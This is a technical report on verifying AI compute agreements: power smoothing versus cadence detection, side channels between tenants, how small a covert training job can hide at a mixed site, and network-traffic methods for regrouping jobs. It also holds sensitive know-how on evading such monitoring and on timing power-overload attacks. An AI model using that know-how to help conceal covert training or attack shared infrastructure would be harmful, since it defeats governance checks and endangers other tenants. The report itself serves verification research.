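Most of these limits are set in megawatts, so they affect large runs most. If a 300 MW run's power drops by 30% in each communication phase, it swings by 90 MW, and the operator must remove 89% of that swing to meet a 10 MW limit. If the drop is 80%, the operator must remove 96% of the swing. A 30 MW run with a 30% drop swings by 9 MW and could meet the limit without smoothing.

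### How much of the swing disappears

The quickest remedy is software that gives the chips extra work whenever their power would dip. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, which reported that training pulses vanished completely, describes its version as a small program that runs constantly on every GPU and performs arithmetic whose results nobody uses. When the program's own instructions start to take longer, a sign that the training job needs the chip, it backs off. The program can draw almost 800 watts per GPU and slows training by less than 3%.

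Choukse and colleagues built a similar program, Firefly, that could hold a GPU at its full rated power. It slowed training by less than 5% but needed many processor cores to read the GPUs' power every millisecond. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another version, which the company tested on real training jobs because it could deploy software quickly on its existing machines.

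This filler work also makes energy readings harder to interpret. It uses power to do real arithmetic, so a verifier who doesn't know how much filler ran can't tell it from hidden computation. Choukse and colleagues considered running a useful low-priority job as filler, but saving and restoring that job's state would delay the smoothing and slow the main run.

Newer chips have power smoothing built in. On Nvidia's GB200, the operator can set how fast power may rise and fall, a minimum power floor, and how long the chip stays at the floor after work stops. The floor can't exceed 90% of rated power, and brief peaks can reach at least 110%, so power can still swing by at least 20% of rated power. If power would otherwise fall to an idle level of 20 to 25%, a 90% floor removes about three quarters of the swing. Choukse and colleagues applied a 90% floor to a recorded training trace in simulation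 and found that it raised energy use by 10.5%. They note that it could not bring a 100 MW job within a 10 MW limit.

Partial smoothing of this kind may leave enough of the signal for a verifier to detect. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, suppressing half of the swing in a band near the cadence lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most 2 percentage points. The loss was far larger when at least 90% of the swing was missing. They did not simulate a power floor, which affects the whole waveform instead of one band.

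Storage flattens the load without burning extra power to fill the dips. It discharges while the chips compute and recharges while they communicate. For a load that drops by ΔP and spends a fraction ρ of each period T computing, complete smoothing takes

E = ρ(1 − ρ) · ΔP · T

of stored energy. According to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026), Nvidia's GB300 racks contain about 65 joules of storage per GPU, which lowers peak grid demand by about 30%. The table estimates what 65 joules could do for a GPU that draws 1,000 watts and computes for 70% of each cycle, assuming that all the energy is usable and none is lost.

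| Drop in power | Length of cycle | Storage needed | Share of the swing 65 J can remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 W | 1 second | 63 J | All |
| 300 W | 5 seconds | 315 J | 21% |
| 800 W | 1 second | 168 J | 39% |
| 800 W | 5 seconds | 840 J | 8% |

Rack storage could therefore erase a shallow 1 Hz rhythm but leave most of a 0.2 Hz rhythm, the one that appeared most often at the Dominion site. This is another reason to extend the tracker's search to lower frequencies. Larger batteries that serve the whole site can smooth out power changes that last minutes.

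NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes three mechanisms to steady power: storage, a power cap and a mode that deliberately burns power. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that burning power makes demand fall more gradually when a job ends. Choukse and colleagues recommend a similar combination, because storage large enough to cover a job's start and end would be expensive and rarely needed.

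Operators can also add energy storage to racks without changing any software. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI*, built a 10 kW prototype that kept the power drawn by a training load from changing faster than a set limit. The parts cost $3,500, so enough for 100 MW would cost $35 million at the same price, though mass production would probably be cheaper.

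The equipment wears out, so a site's signal may change even if its jobs do not. Oracle puts the service life of Nvidia's built-in smoothing at one to two years, depending on use. Choukse and colleagues, whose paper has Nvidia co-authors, call the GB200 feature's expected life reasonable compared with a typical GPU's five-year life, but say that only real use will settle the matter.

### Where a meter can still find the rhythm

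A flat power reading at the grid connection doesn't rule out training at the site. Smoothing isn't evidence of concealment either, since an operator may need it to get a grid connection.

The new grid rules put fast meters where smoothing hides the most detail. CAISO's proposal calls for phasor measurement units on every main transformer that stream readings to the transmission company. Fingrid requires continuous recordings at the grid connection at least 50 times a second. Both would be fast enough for the tracker, but the meters sit on the grid side of any on-site storage.

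Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the energy storage and the chips, where the load still shows the training rhythm, or on the storage itself. In a hypothetical example, the chips repeatedly draw 100 MW for 0.7 seconds while computing and 70 MW for 0.3 seconds while communicating, and a lossless battery keeps the grid supply at a steady 91 MW. The battery must deliver 9 MW during computing and absorb 21 MW during communication, so its power follows the training rhythm exactly, but inverted.

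These meters can stay outside the computers if the energy storage serves a row of racks or the whole site. But Choukse and colleagues argue that racks are the best place for storage, because they already contain the converters from alternating to direct current, and storing energy there protects the equipment upstream from the swings. A verifier would then need meters inside the racks, which at the largest sites means thousands of racks.

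Software filler flattens the power draw of the chip itself, so moving the meter doesn't help. There is no energy store to measure, and power in the cable feeding the chip is as steady as at the grid connection. If the filler were perfect, a meter that samples slowly enough to be practical for a whole site would detect no rhythm anywhere between the chip and the grid connection.

Some of the operator's own instruments would be more useful to a verifier than others. The power-capping system on the 100 MW-scale cluster records power every second and averages it over seven seconds, which would average out a 1 Hz cycle. Choukse and colleagues propose a faster safety system that would continuously calculate power spectra across the data center and intervene when it detected a dangerous oscillation. Its records would be very close to what a verifier needs, but the operator would control them.

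Some periodic power signals can get past energy storage. In an authorized experiment described in *Rented Oscillations* (2026), researchers varied the load on several processor nodes of one of the world's 20 fastest supercomputers at 1 Hz. In their laboratory about a kilometer away, on the same substation, the voltage rose and fell by 0.2 volts at the same frequency, even though the supercomputer reportedly had batteries and flywheels. However, the researchers knew the frequency and starting time, which makes a signal much easier to recognize than that of an undeclared run with an unknown rhythm.

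### What tenants can learn about their neighbors

Security researchers have studied similar leaks in colocation buildings. They worried that a malicious tenant could use the leaks to learn when the other tenants were using the most power, and time an attempt to overload the shared supply.

Islam and Ren found this information in the voltage at an ordinary outlet. A server's power supply contains a circuit that switches on and off tens of thousands of times a second, which leaves small ripples in the voltage of the shared wiring. The ripples grow as the server draws more power. Different models of power supply switch at slightly different frequencies, so their ripples fall into groups by frequency.

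The researchers tested the method for 12 hours on 13 servers divided among four tenants. They replayed power traces based partly on Facebook and Baidu workloads. For the three tenants under observation, the strength of the ripples correlated with actual power over time at 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 is a perfect match. An attacker who acted no more than 10% of the time could use 64% of the periods when an overload was possible, though half of the attempts would fail.

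These results show how each tenant's total power rose and fell, but not its value in watts or the kind of work behind it. The method could tell tenants apart because their power supplies differed, and two tenants with the same power supply model could merge into one group. It also analyzed voltage in one-second windows, which are too long to follow a 1 Hz cadence. Islam and Ren list direct-current wiring as one possible defense, since the switching circuit exists to handle alternating current.

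Heat and sound reveal less. *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017) estimated other tenants' power from the hot air that recirculates from their servers. *Why Some Like It Loud* (Islam, Yang and colleagues, 2018) used cooling-fan noise instead and detected more than half of the attack opportunities. Both methods work only within about 5 to 10 meters and lag behind the servers' power by a minute or more. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) also used sound, to sort a server's power into four levels. Liquid-cooled racks would probably leak less heat and sound because they give off less hot air and need fewer fans.

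*Online Allocation with Differential Privacy* (2026) argues that tenants could learn more from the signals they exchange to stay within a shared energy budget. Someone who knew when another tenant usually ran its jobs could watch the signals at those times and guess whether the work was training or inference. The paper doesn't support this argument with measurements, and a heavy load alone would not distinguish training from a busy chat service.

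A verifier's meter could leak information in the same way. Islam and Ren measured voltage ripples between about 63 and 70 kilohertz, and a recorder fast enough to capture them could track tenants who never agreed to monitoring. The cadence tracker needs only a few power readings a second, so the verifier could filter out the ripples before storing any data.

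## How small a training job can hide in a mixed site?

The training run in most of Kimpson and colleagues' simulations used 90% of the site's peak power. At a large site, a covert training job could break an agreement while using less than 1%. Whether a verifier could find it depends on how many chips the job needs to cross a legal threshold, and how many it can use before its repeating power pattern can be distinguished from the rest of the site's metered load. The first number can be calculated directly. Nobody has measured the second, but the simulation's parameters give a rough estimate.

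### How many chips it takes to break a rule

Laws and proposals often set thresholds for the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists several. The EU AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency and incident-reporting duties above 10²⁶. An international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025 would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and fine-tuning above 10²³. It would allow training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations under monitoring.

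The number of chips a run needs is

n = C/(r·T)

Here C is the number of operations, r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second, and T is the length of the run in seconds. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁵ operations in 30 days takes about 3,900 chips. At 2 kW per chip, the run draws 7.7 MW, or 0.8% of the IT power of a 1 gigawatt (GW) site. A run of 10²⁴ operations in the same time takes about 390 chips and draws 0.08% of the site's IT power.

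Both chip figures are realistic for new equipment. Microsoft's Atlanta racks draw 140 kW for 72 GPUs, or 1.94 kW per GPU including its share of the host processors and switches. A rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second is 44% of the B300's 16-bit peak. The peak is twice as high in an 8-bit format, so training in one could halve the number of chips needed.

Older chips would use a larger share of the site's power. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a collection of GPU power measurements, lists the H100's 16-bit peak as 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that peak, the 10²⁵ run would need about 9,800 H100s. Based on Parshall's figure of 26 kW for 16 H100s with cooling, these chips would draw 16 MW, or 1.6% of the site's power.

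The length of the run matters more than the type of chip. The table assumes 10¹⁵ useful operations per second and a site with 500,000 chips.

| Operations | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1,650 chips (0.33%) | 390 (0.08%) | 130 (0.03%) | 32 (0.006%) |
| 10²⁵ | 16,500 (3.3%) | 3,900 (0.8%) | 1,300 (0.26%) | 320 (0.06%) |
| 10²⁶ | 165,000 (33%) | 39,000 (7.7%) | 13,000 (2.6%) | 3,200 (0.6%) |

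These figures count all of a run's chips, but some may not follow the training rhythm. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own scored attempts at tasks, is largely inference, and considers a developer who spends only 5% of its compute on updating the model. With that split, only about 190 of the 3,900 chips in the 10²⁵ run would do synchronized updates. The others would generate text, and their power draw would look like serving.

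### How the signal and the noise grow

A synchronous training run on n chips has n times the power swing of one chip, while fluctuations in independent serving groups partly cancel. If each of M groups typically varies by σ, their total typically varies by only σ√M. If something moves all the groups together, such as a shared power controller, the fluctuations no longer cancel and the total variation grows in proportion to M.

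A group here means the chips that run one copy of a model together. Suppose a site has C chips in independent groups of g chips each. Let a be the strength of the training line per chip, and b the strength of one chip's serving noise at the same frequency. The chips within a group vary together, so each group contributes bg. There are C/g groups, which makes the site's noise bg√(C/g), or b√(gC). The training line is as strong as this noise when

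n = (b/a)·√(gC)

and the job's site share is then

n/C = (b/a)·√(g/C)

At a site four times as large, the job could use twice as many chips before its line matched the noise, but those chips would make up half as large a share of the site.

### A worked example

This example applies Kimpson and colleagues' parameters to a site whose 500,000 chips serve models in independent groups of eight. Power is measured in multiples of one chip's peak draw.

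- **Training line.** In the simulated training, power drops by 30% for about a third of each cycle. The part of this pattern that repeats exactly once per cycle has a typical (root-mean-square) size of √2 × 0.3 × sin(0.675π)/π, or 0.115 per chip.
- **Line width.** Small differences in iteration length spread the line over about 0.063 Hz, almost exactly the width of one of the tracker's frequency bins. Only about half of its power falls in the central bin, which reduces its strength there to a = 0.081.
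- **Serving noise.** The simulated serving varies by about 0.43 per chip, between 0.1 and 4 Hz. One bin covers 1/62 of that range, and the strength falls with the square root, so b = 0.43/√62 = 0.055.
- **Whole site.** The total noise in one bin is 0.055 × √(8 × 500,000), or about 109.

The line therefore matches the noise in a single 16-second frame when n is 109/0.081, or about 1,340 chips, which is 0.27% of the site. A simpler calculation that ignores the line's width and the slow changes in how intensely the simulated service decodes gives about 880 chips, which is too optimistic for the verifier.

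The tracker compares spectral power, which grows with the square of the swing. The 3,900-chip job would have about eight times the spectral power of the noise in its bin, so it would stand out. The 390-chip job would add only about 8% to the noise and would be invisible in one frame.

### How much longer observation helps

The noise in a bin varies randomly from frame to frame by about as much as its average. Averaging K separate frames reduces this variation by a factor of √K. Suppose the verifier raises an alarm when a bin exceeds its expected level by four standard deviations, or 4/√K times the average noise. For a full day of readings, this threshold keeps the false-alarm rate below about 1 in 1,000, even with 23 bins to search.

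A job's excess power grows with n², so the smallest visible job is

n = 1,340 × √(4/√K) = 2,680/K^(1/4)

A job of exactly this size would raise an alarm about half the time.

| Observation time | Separate frames (K) | Excess needed over the noise | Smallest visible job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 19 | 92% | 1,300 chips (0.26%) |
| 1 hour | 225 | 27% | 690 (0.14%) |
| 1 day | 5,400 | 5.4% | 310 (0.06%) |
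| 30 days | 162,000 | 1.0% | 130 (0.03%) |

In theory, one day of data would be enough to find the 390-chip job, but the verifier would need to know the serving fleet's normal spectrum to within about 5%. If that spectrum always had a slight bump near 0.9 Hz, it would look the same as a small training job, and more data would only make the verifier more confident in the false alarm.

The line would also have to stay in one bin. If the cadence wandered evenly over ten bins, the 390-chip job would add less than 1% to each. The tracker can follow a wandering line only if it is reasonably clear in individual frames, and this one is not. At the Dominion site, the rhythms lasted for days or longer, and *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* describes AI training loads that abruptly change their consumption every few days. A month-long average would therefore probably mix several rhythms.

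An operator can also make a training job harder to detect by running it on fewer chips for longer. Halving the number of chips doubles the job's duration, but doubling the observation time lowers the smallest detectable size by only 16%. A 10²⁴ run lasting a year needs 32 chips, while a year of ideal observation would reveal only jobs of about 70 chips or more.

### Checking the estimate against measured power

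The simulated serving in the example may be noisier than real serving. Its power near the cadence varies by about 80% of its mean. *From Servers to Sites*, which builds simulated sites from measurements of real GPU servers, found that one server's power varied by 58% over a full day. That figure includes slow changes as well as fast ones, so the variation around 1 Hz should be smaller. If real serving is half as noisy as in the simulation, a training job with half as many chips would be visible.

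The available sensors can't confirm this. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* that their GPU's power reading updated only about every half second and might average over a full second. Wang and colleagues' serving data also use a smoothed reading, which weakens peaks shorter than a second. This smoothing makes serving look steadier than it is at the frequencies that matter most for tracking.

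A rough check is still possible. Li and colleagues recorded 100 power traces from a consumer graphics card serving a small language model, then simulated 10,000 independent servers by adding up randomly shifted pieces of those traces. Under heavy load, the fastest change in the simulated fleet's power within a 30-second window stayed below 2.9 MW per minute, or 4.8 kW per tenth of a second, 99% of the time.

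The cards are rated at 450 watts, so a training job whose power drops by 30% would produce a step of 135 watts per card. Thirty-six cards would match the serving fleet's largest step. If each eight-chip group in the worked example behaved like one of these cards but with eight times the power, the matching job would have about 700 chips. This is about half the earlier estimate of 1,340, which is reasonable agreement for two such different methods, especially since the sensor probably understated the serving steps.

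Real training swings may also be deeper than 30%. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) assumes that an H100's power falls almost to idle between compute phases. It calculates a once-per-cycle component about twice as strong, relative to peak power, as the one in the worked example. With that figure, the one-frame limit falls to about 680 chips. But the paper also gives iteration periods of one to ten seconds, and the main line would fall below the tracker's search range for any run that takes longer than about three seconds per iteration.

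### When serving groups move together

Wang and colleagues found that GPUs sharing one copy of a model raise and lower their power together. Their changes add up without cancelling out, so larger serving groups produce more noise. If each group in the worked example were a whole rack of 72 chips instead of eight chips, the noise would be three times as strong. The one-frame limit would rise to about 4,000 chips, and the 10²⁵ job would no longer stand out in a single frame.

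Li and colleagues tested what happens when separate servers move together. They gave some of their 10,000 simulated servers the same trace with the same timing, and measured how much the fleet's fastest power changes grew:

| Share of servers in step | Increase in the fastest changes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 times |
| 5% | 8 times |
| 20% | 32 times |
| 100% | About 158 times |

The effect would be similar in the worked example. If 1% of the 62,500 groups moved together near 1 Hz, the total noise would be 2.7 times as strong and the one-frame limit would rise to about 3,600 chips. If all of them did, the limit would rise to about 335,000 chips, or two thirds of the site.

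Ordinary users are unlikely to cause this, because they don't synchronize their requests to within a fraction of a second. Shared equipment is a more likely cause. At this site, if a site-wide power controller produced a regular variation of 0.1% of the chips' combined peak power, it would create a line as strong as the one from a training job of about 4,300 chips.

Serving software can also produce regular power swings. In Wang and colleagues' tests, when a server always had the same number of requests in progress, many of them started and finished together, so power rose and fell with a period close to the average time taken to answer a request. For example, at 50 tokens per second a 512-token answer takes about ten seconds, so the main frequency would be about 0.1 Hz, below the tracker's range. Shorter answers could bring the frequency into range, although the swings from separate servers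 would still partly cancel unless their requests started in step.

### Daily demand and bursts

User demand does synchronize servers over longer periods. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* estimated hourly power from 185 days of usage records for 155,410 Alibaba GPUs that ran training, live serving, batch inference and development work. The fleet's power typically varied by 6% between its lowest and highest points in a day. At a 1 GW site, the same percentage would be about 60 MW, or eight times the power of the 3,900-chip job.

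Those clusters also moved together more than they would by chance. Across ten of them, the variance of the total was about three times what it would be if the clusters were independent. Time of day, day of the week and changes in capacity explained only about a third of the excess, and the study could not identify the cause of the rest. A verifier therefore can't remove these swings just by subtracting a typical weekday's pattern.

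Demand is irregular over shorter periods as well. *DualScale* (2026), a study of energy-efficient serving, found bursts at every scale from seconds to hours in a week of requests to Microsoft's Azure service. In *From Servers to Sites*, combining 240 simulated servers reduced the relative variation from 0.583 to 0.127. If the servers had varied independently, it would have fallen to about 0.04. Most of the remaining variation probably comes from the daily cycle, since the request streams were shifted to keep shorter bursts from coinciding.

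These slower changes should do little harm to the tracker, which compares each frequency with others in the same 16 seconds. But they make it hard to spot a covert job from a rise in the site's average power. In *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps*, Majumder, Yu and Xie (2026) simulated a site where live serving had priority and batch jobs waited for free GPUs. Total power was often steadiest when the site ran a mixture of the two, although sharp changes over 15 minutes remained. A job that starts when serving demand falls could therefore leave the total almost unchanged.

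The largest gap in the evidence is whether serving groups are independent near 1 Hz, as assumed. Li and colleagues and *From Servers to Sites* randomly shifted their traces before adding them up. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026), which simulates data centers to study grid voltage, did the same because detailed public power measurements were not available. The cancellation in these studies is partly a result of this random shifting. The Alibaba records show how real clusters move together, but only from hour to hour.

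### Permitted training as cover

A large permitted training run could hide a covert job better than serving does. The run's iterations vary in length and power, which produces noise at frequencies outside its main spectral line, though weaker than the line itself. All the run's chips share these variations, so the noise grows in proportion to the number of chips, rather than with the square root of that number, as it would if the chips varied independently.

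Kimpson and colleagues report that the spectral power of their simulated serving was about four orders of magnitude above the meter's own noise, and that of the training background was about three. For the same peak power, the training background therefore has roughly a tenth of the spectral power of a single serving group. In a real serving fleet, though, the fluctuations of thousands of groups partly cancel, which doesn't happen in a synchronous training run.

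Suppose 100,000 of the 500,000 chips in the worked example run a permitted training job. Its background noise in one bin would be about 0.055 × √0.1 × 100,000, or 1,700, compared with 109 from a site full of serving. The one-frame limit would rise to about 21,000 chips, more than five times the size of the 10²⁵ job. This estimate is very rough because it uses rounded figures and assumes every variation affects the whole run at once.

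The permitted run would also set off the tracker by itself. Its swing would be 26 times that of a 3,900-chip job, and the tracker reports only the strongest path. A verifier would have to look for a second, much weaker line among the permitted run's own lines at multiples of its cadence. That could be difficult. The real training load examined in *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* had many such lines, and the background between them shifted over time. At a site like this, a new line could come from a covert job or from a change in the permitted one.

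The covert chips might not produce a separate line. If a declared run of 100,000 chips secretly used another 3,900 in the same synchronized job, its power swing would grow by only 4%. The verifier couldn't count chips that accurately from the swing, because estimates of how far each chip's power drops range from 30% to almost the full difference between peak and idle.

Many small permitted runs could cause a similar problem. The agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed would allow a site to run a hundred 30-day training jobs of 300 chips each, since each would stay below 10²⁴ operations. If their cadences were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, every bin would contain about six lines. A covert job only slightly over the limit would look much like the permitted ones.

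### What the dilution test measured

Kimpson and colleagues tested smaller site shares by lowering the main training run's share of peak power in steps from 90% to 20%, and the tracker detected every run at every setting. However, none of the freed power went to serving. It went to the four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs already in the background, so the test is not strong evidence that the tracker can find a job using a fifth of a mixed site.

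When the main run had 20% of peak power, each of these eight jobs had 10%, so the entire site was training or fine-tuning. The test compared this site with the usual serving-dominated one, so it shows that the tracker can distinguish a site full of training jobs from one that mostly serves models, but not that it can find a single training job among serving.

The arithmetic from the worked example suggests that this would be much harder. If a run with 20% of peak power shared a site with one serving group as noisy as the simulated one, it would add only about 14% to the noise in its bin, while detecting it from five minutes of readings would require about 92%. With many independent serving groups, the noise would be lower and the same run would be easy to find, so the result depends heavily on how the other 80% of the site behaves.

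Another test by Kimpson and colleagues is closer to what a verifier would face. A training run made up half of the metered load, and unrelated work made up the rest. All three of the more elaborate detectors described earlier caught the run in all 200 recordings. They did not test any share below 20%, so no simulation has yet covered the shares that a 30-day run would need to reach the treaty proposal's threshold (0.08%) or the EU's (0.8%).

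### Rhythm and energy at large sites

Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted training run makes their detector's alarms ambiguous. They say a verifier would need energy measurements to work out which run a line belongs to and how large that run is. But energy accounting gets worse as a site grows, because its main uncertainties don't cancel. If the verifier's estimate of the energy per operation is 1% too high for one chip, it is probably too high for every chip of that type.

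The table compares the one-frame limit from the worked example with β = 0.059, the lowest bound on hidden compute that *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* reaches without directly measuring overhead. No verifier can currently meet the conditions for that bound, and applying it to a whole site assumes that the result for one chip can be multiplied by the number of chips.

| Chips at the site | Job whose line matches the serving noise | Hidden work that energy accounting could miss |
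|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 190 chips (1.9%) | 590 chips' full capacity (5.9%) |
| 100,000 | 600 (0.6%) | 5,900 (5.9%) |
| 500,000 | 1,340 (0.27%) | 29,500 (5.9%) |

A verifier would need to account for all but 0.8% of a 1 GW site's energy to rule out a 30-day run of 10²⁵ operations. Even the best predictions for known training jobs, by Enskat and Wiesner, were off by about 1%. An error of that size at this site would be 10 MW, more than the covert job would draw.

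Energy accounting has the advantage of covering every kind of computation, including unsynchronized training and the text generation in reinforcement learning. But it would still be too imprecise to rule out the reinforcement-learning job described earlier, whose 3,900 chips draw 0.8% of the site's power. The tracker would miss it too, because it works only on the 190 chips doing updates, and those would be too few to detect even after a day of ideal observation.

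## Can network traffic show which machines belong to one job?

The reinforcement-learning job that neither the cadence tracker nor energy accounting catches would still show up in network traffic, because its 190 training chips must keep sending the updated model to the roughly 3,700 chips that generate text. A power meter measures the combined power of all the jobs, but packets carry addresses, so network traffic is already divided into transfers between pairs of machines. The verifier only has to work out which pairs belong to the same job.

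### Counters, flow records and packet capture

A verifier can record traffic on a link to the spine, the upper tier of switches, at three levels of detail. A counter adds up the bytes that pass through a port. A flow record gives the source, destination, size and time of a transfer, but not its content. Full packet capture copies the packets themselves, including their content.

| Data collected | What it reveals | Main drawback |
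|---|---|---|
| Byte counter | Total traffic on the link over time | Adds all jobs together |
| Flow records | Which addresses exchanged data, how much and when | An address identifies a network card, not a customer or a purpose |
| Full packet capture | The content as well, if it is unencrypted | Fills storage quickly and exposes tenants' secrets |

Switch counters have the same problem as a shared power meter because they combine traffic from different jobs. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese cluster of 800 H100s in 100 servers. While one job was running on 32 servers, the switches in one half of the cluster recorded spine-link traffic that ranged from 616 to 1,232 gigabytes per second within a few seconds. A separate six-server job had inflated the figures, and the researchers concluded that they could not attribute the switch counter readings to individual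 jobs. Capturing all of this traffic would have been impractical, because even at the lower rate a copy would fill the cluster's 2-petabyte storage system in 54 minutes.

A traffic counter is more useful when the verifier knows exactly what should be running. *FlowPulse* (2025) looks for network faults by checking whether the traffic at each switch repeats from one exchange to the next. When all the machines on a network with 32 lower-tier switches took part in the same exchange, it found a single link that was corrupting 1.5% of its traffic. An undeclared job would probably disturb this regular pattern too, but traffic at a mixed site doesn't follow a single pattern.

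Flow records avoid the summing problem, although an address may not belong to only one tenant. According to *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (2026), independent organizations increasingly share the same accelerators and network cards in clusters that serve models, so the paper's tracing system adds a tenant number to each record. *ScaleAcross* (2026) similarly gives every training workload its own virtual-network number, and in tests, machines with different numbers could not reach one another. A verifier who could read these numbers could sort the traffic at once, but the operator assigns them, so they are another kind of operator declaration.

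### How LLMPrism reconstructs jobs

LLMPrism uses network traffic to identify which machines belong to the same training job. Jiang and colleagues (2025) built it to find slow or faulty machines at Huawei Cloud without looking inside customers' jobs, and it has run on a production platform there since October 2024. The switches copy traffic to a collector, which turns it into flow records. The operator also supplies the network topology, including which network card is in which server.

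In an invented example, servers A to G each have two GPUs, and each GPU has its own network card, numbered 1 or 2. Traffic between servers travels only between cards with the same number, as it does in many AI clusters. Two jobs are running:

- **Job X** uses A, B, C and D. It splits its model into two consecutive stages, a method called pipeline parallelism. A and B each hold a copy of the first stage, and C and D each hold a copy of the second.
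- **Job Y** uses E, F and G. Each server holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. The copies then combine their updates, which is called data parallelism. Job X also does this between its two copies.

The first step is to group the cards that exchange traffic, directly or through other cards. A1 and D1 each exchange data with B1 and C1, so these four form a group. The number 2 cards of the same servers form another. Job Y also produces two groups, for a total of four.

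The two halves of job X appear separate because GPUs inside a server communicate over NVLink, and that traffic does not pass through the switches. LLMPrism therefore merges groups that share servers. This leaves two groups, A to D and E to G, which match the two jobs.

Next, it finds the long gaps between transfers, which separate one training step from the next. Suppose A1 and B1 begin very short transfers at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, then at 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 seconds, and again from 10.0 seconds. Each step then takes five seconds.

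Transfer sizes distinguish pipeline parallelism from data parallelism. Pipeline stages repeatedly pass along blocks of intermediate results that are all the same size, while data-parallel copies exchange model updates in pieces of several sizes.

| Pair | Transfers in one step | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A1–C1 | 16 of 50 MB | Pipeline |
| A1–B1 | Two of 400 MB, one of 150 MB | Data-parallel |
| E1–F1 | Two of 300 MB, one of 90 MB | Data-parallel |

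Together with the other pairs, this shows that job X has two stages and two copies, even though nobody has read any packet's contents.

Jiang and colleagues report 100% accuracy in identifying jobs from one minute of flow records, and they illustrate the method on 2,880 GPUs. Their reconstructed timelines were off by less than 0.3%, or less than 15 milliseconds in a five-second step.

Grouping like this could expose the 3,900 covert chips that a declared run of 100,000 chips could hide from a power meter. At 72 GPUs per rack, the covert chips would fill about 54 racks, and their addresses would appear in the same group as those of the declared machines. A verifier could find them by comparing the group with a list of declared machines.

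The Huawei results are weaker evidence of what a verifier could achieve. The platform ran training, its customers had no reason to hide their jobs, and its operator provided accurate topology and traffic data. The gaps between training steps may also be harder to find elsewhere. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) describes most AI training traffic as long-lived flows with no idle periods. A log with one record per flow would show which machines communicated, but not when each step happened.

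Even a perfect grouping would include only machines that communicate during the recording. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a single actor may coordinate workloads that seem to come from many customers, and split one workload into parts that run in parallel or one after another. If a job stops and another continues training the same model a week later on different machines, flow records from the two periods would show two jobs.

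### Recognizing machines by their bursts

Alibaba Cloud can't easily record individual connections because its customers run training inside containers (packages that hold their code and data), and the company does not want to modify the network software inside them. So in *SkeletonHunter*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) instead measured the throughput of each network card once a second. Their system covers more than 40,000 GPUs running about 2,000 training tasks at a time.

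When several copies of a model train together, cards in the same position in each copy send data in similar bursts. SkeletonHunter calculates how the spectrum of each card's traffic changes over time and groups cards with similar spectra. It favors groups of equal size and never puts two cards from one server in the same group. The order of the groups' bursts reveals the order of the pipeline stages.

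One-second readings are fast enough because a training round on this platform typically lasts about 30 seconds. A 30-second cycle has a frequency of 0.03 Hz, a tenth of the lowest frequency the power tracker searches, so traffic counters may reveal some runs that the tracker would miss.

SkeletonHunter found network failures with 98.2% precision and 99.3% recall over six months, but these figures do not measure how well it grouped the cards. Alibaba also already knows which containers belong to each task, so the system only has to work out how the machines within a task are arranged. A verifier starting with a whole site would lack that information and could confuse two unrelated jobs with similar traffic rhythms. The verifier also would not know the size of each job, which SkeletonHunter uses to choose its groups.

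The verifier would also have to repeat the grouping often, because a record of which machines formed a job could be wrong a day later. About half of the containers on Alibaba's platform last less than an hour. Operators may also move long-running jobs. *MonkeyTree* (Zabreyko, Wang and Ghobadi, 2026) proposes moving parts of training jobs between racks to reduce congestion. In a simulation of 1,024 GPUs at 80% load, its system planned such moves about every 102 minutes, and each move added about nine seconds of overhead on a small test system.

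### Shared services and model serving

Suppose the seven servers in the invented example also read their data from a storage server, S, through the same network cards. Card S1 exchanges traffic with both A1 and E1, so the first step now joins jobs X and Y into one group. A gateway that passes users' requests to several services would join those services in the same way.

The verifier could leave S out of the calculation, but it would probably have to take the operator's word that S only provides storage. The network design at some sites avoids this problem. SAKURAONE has physically separate networks for training and storage, with dedicated cards for each, so a record of its training network would not include file transfers.

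A minimum traffic volume might also separate training links from storage links. Zabreyko and colleagues list 840 gigabytes of data-parallel traffic for one iteration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GPUs. If an iteration takes 30 seconds, that is about 100 terabytes an hour. For a job of similar model size on 256 GPUs, Konishi and colleagues planned for saved copies of several terabytes every hour. A threshold between these volumes would separate the two kinds of link, though a smaller training job might fall below it.

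Merging groups by server can cause the same kind of error. If one customer used card 1 in servers A to D and another used card 2 in the same servers, LLMPrism's second step would treat the two customers' jobs as one. This is less of a problem for very large jobs, which *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* says often run in isolation. But Alibaba's servers can host containers from several customers at once.

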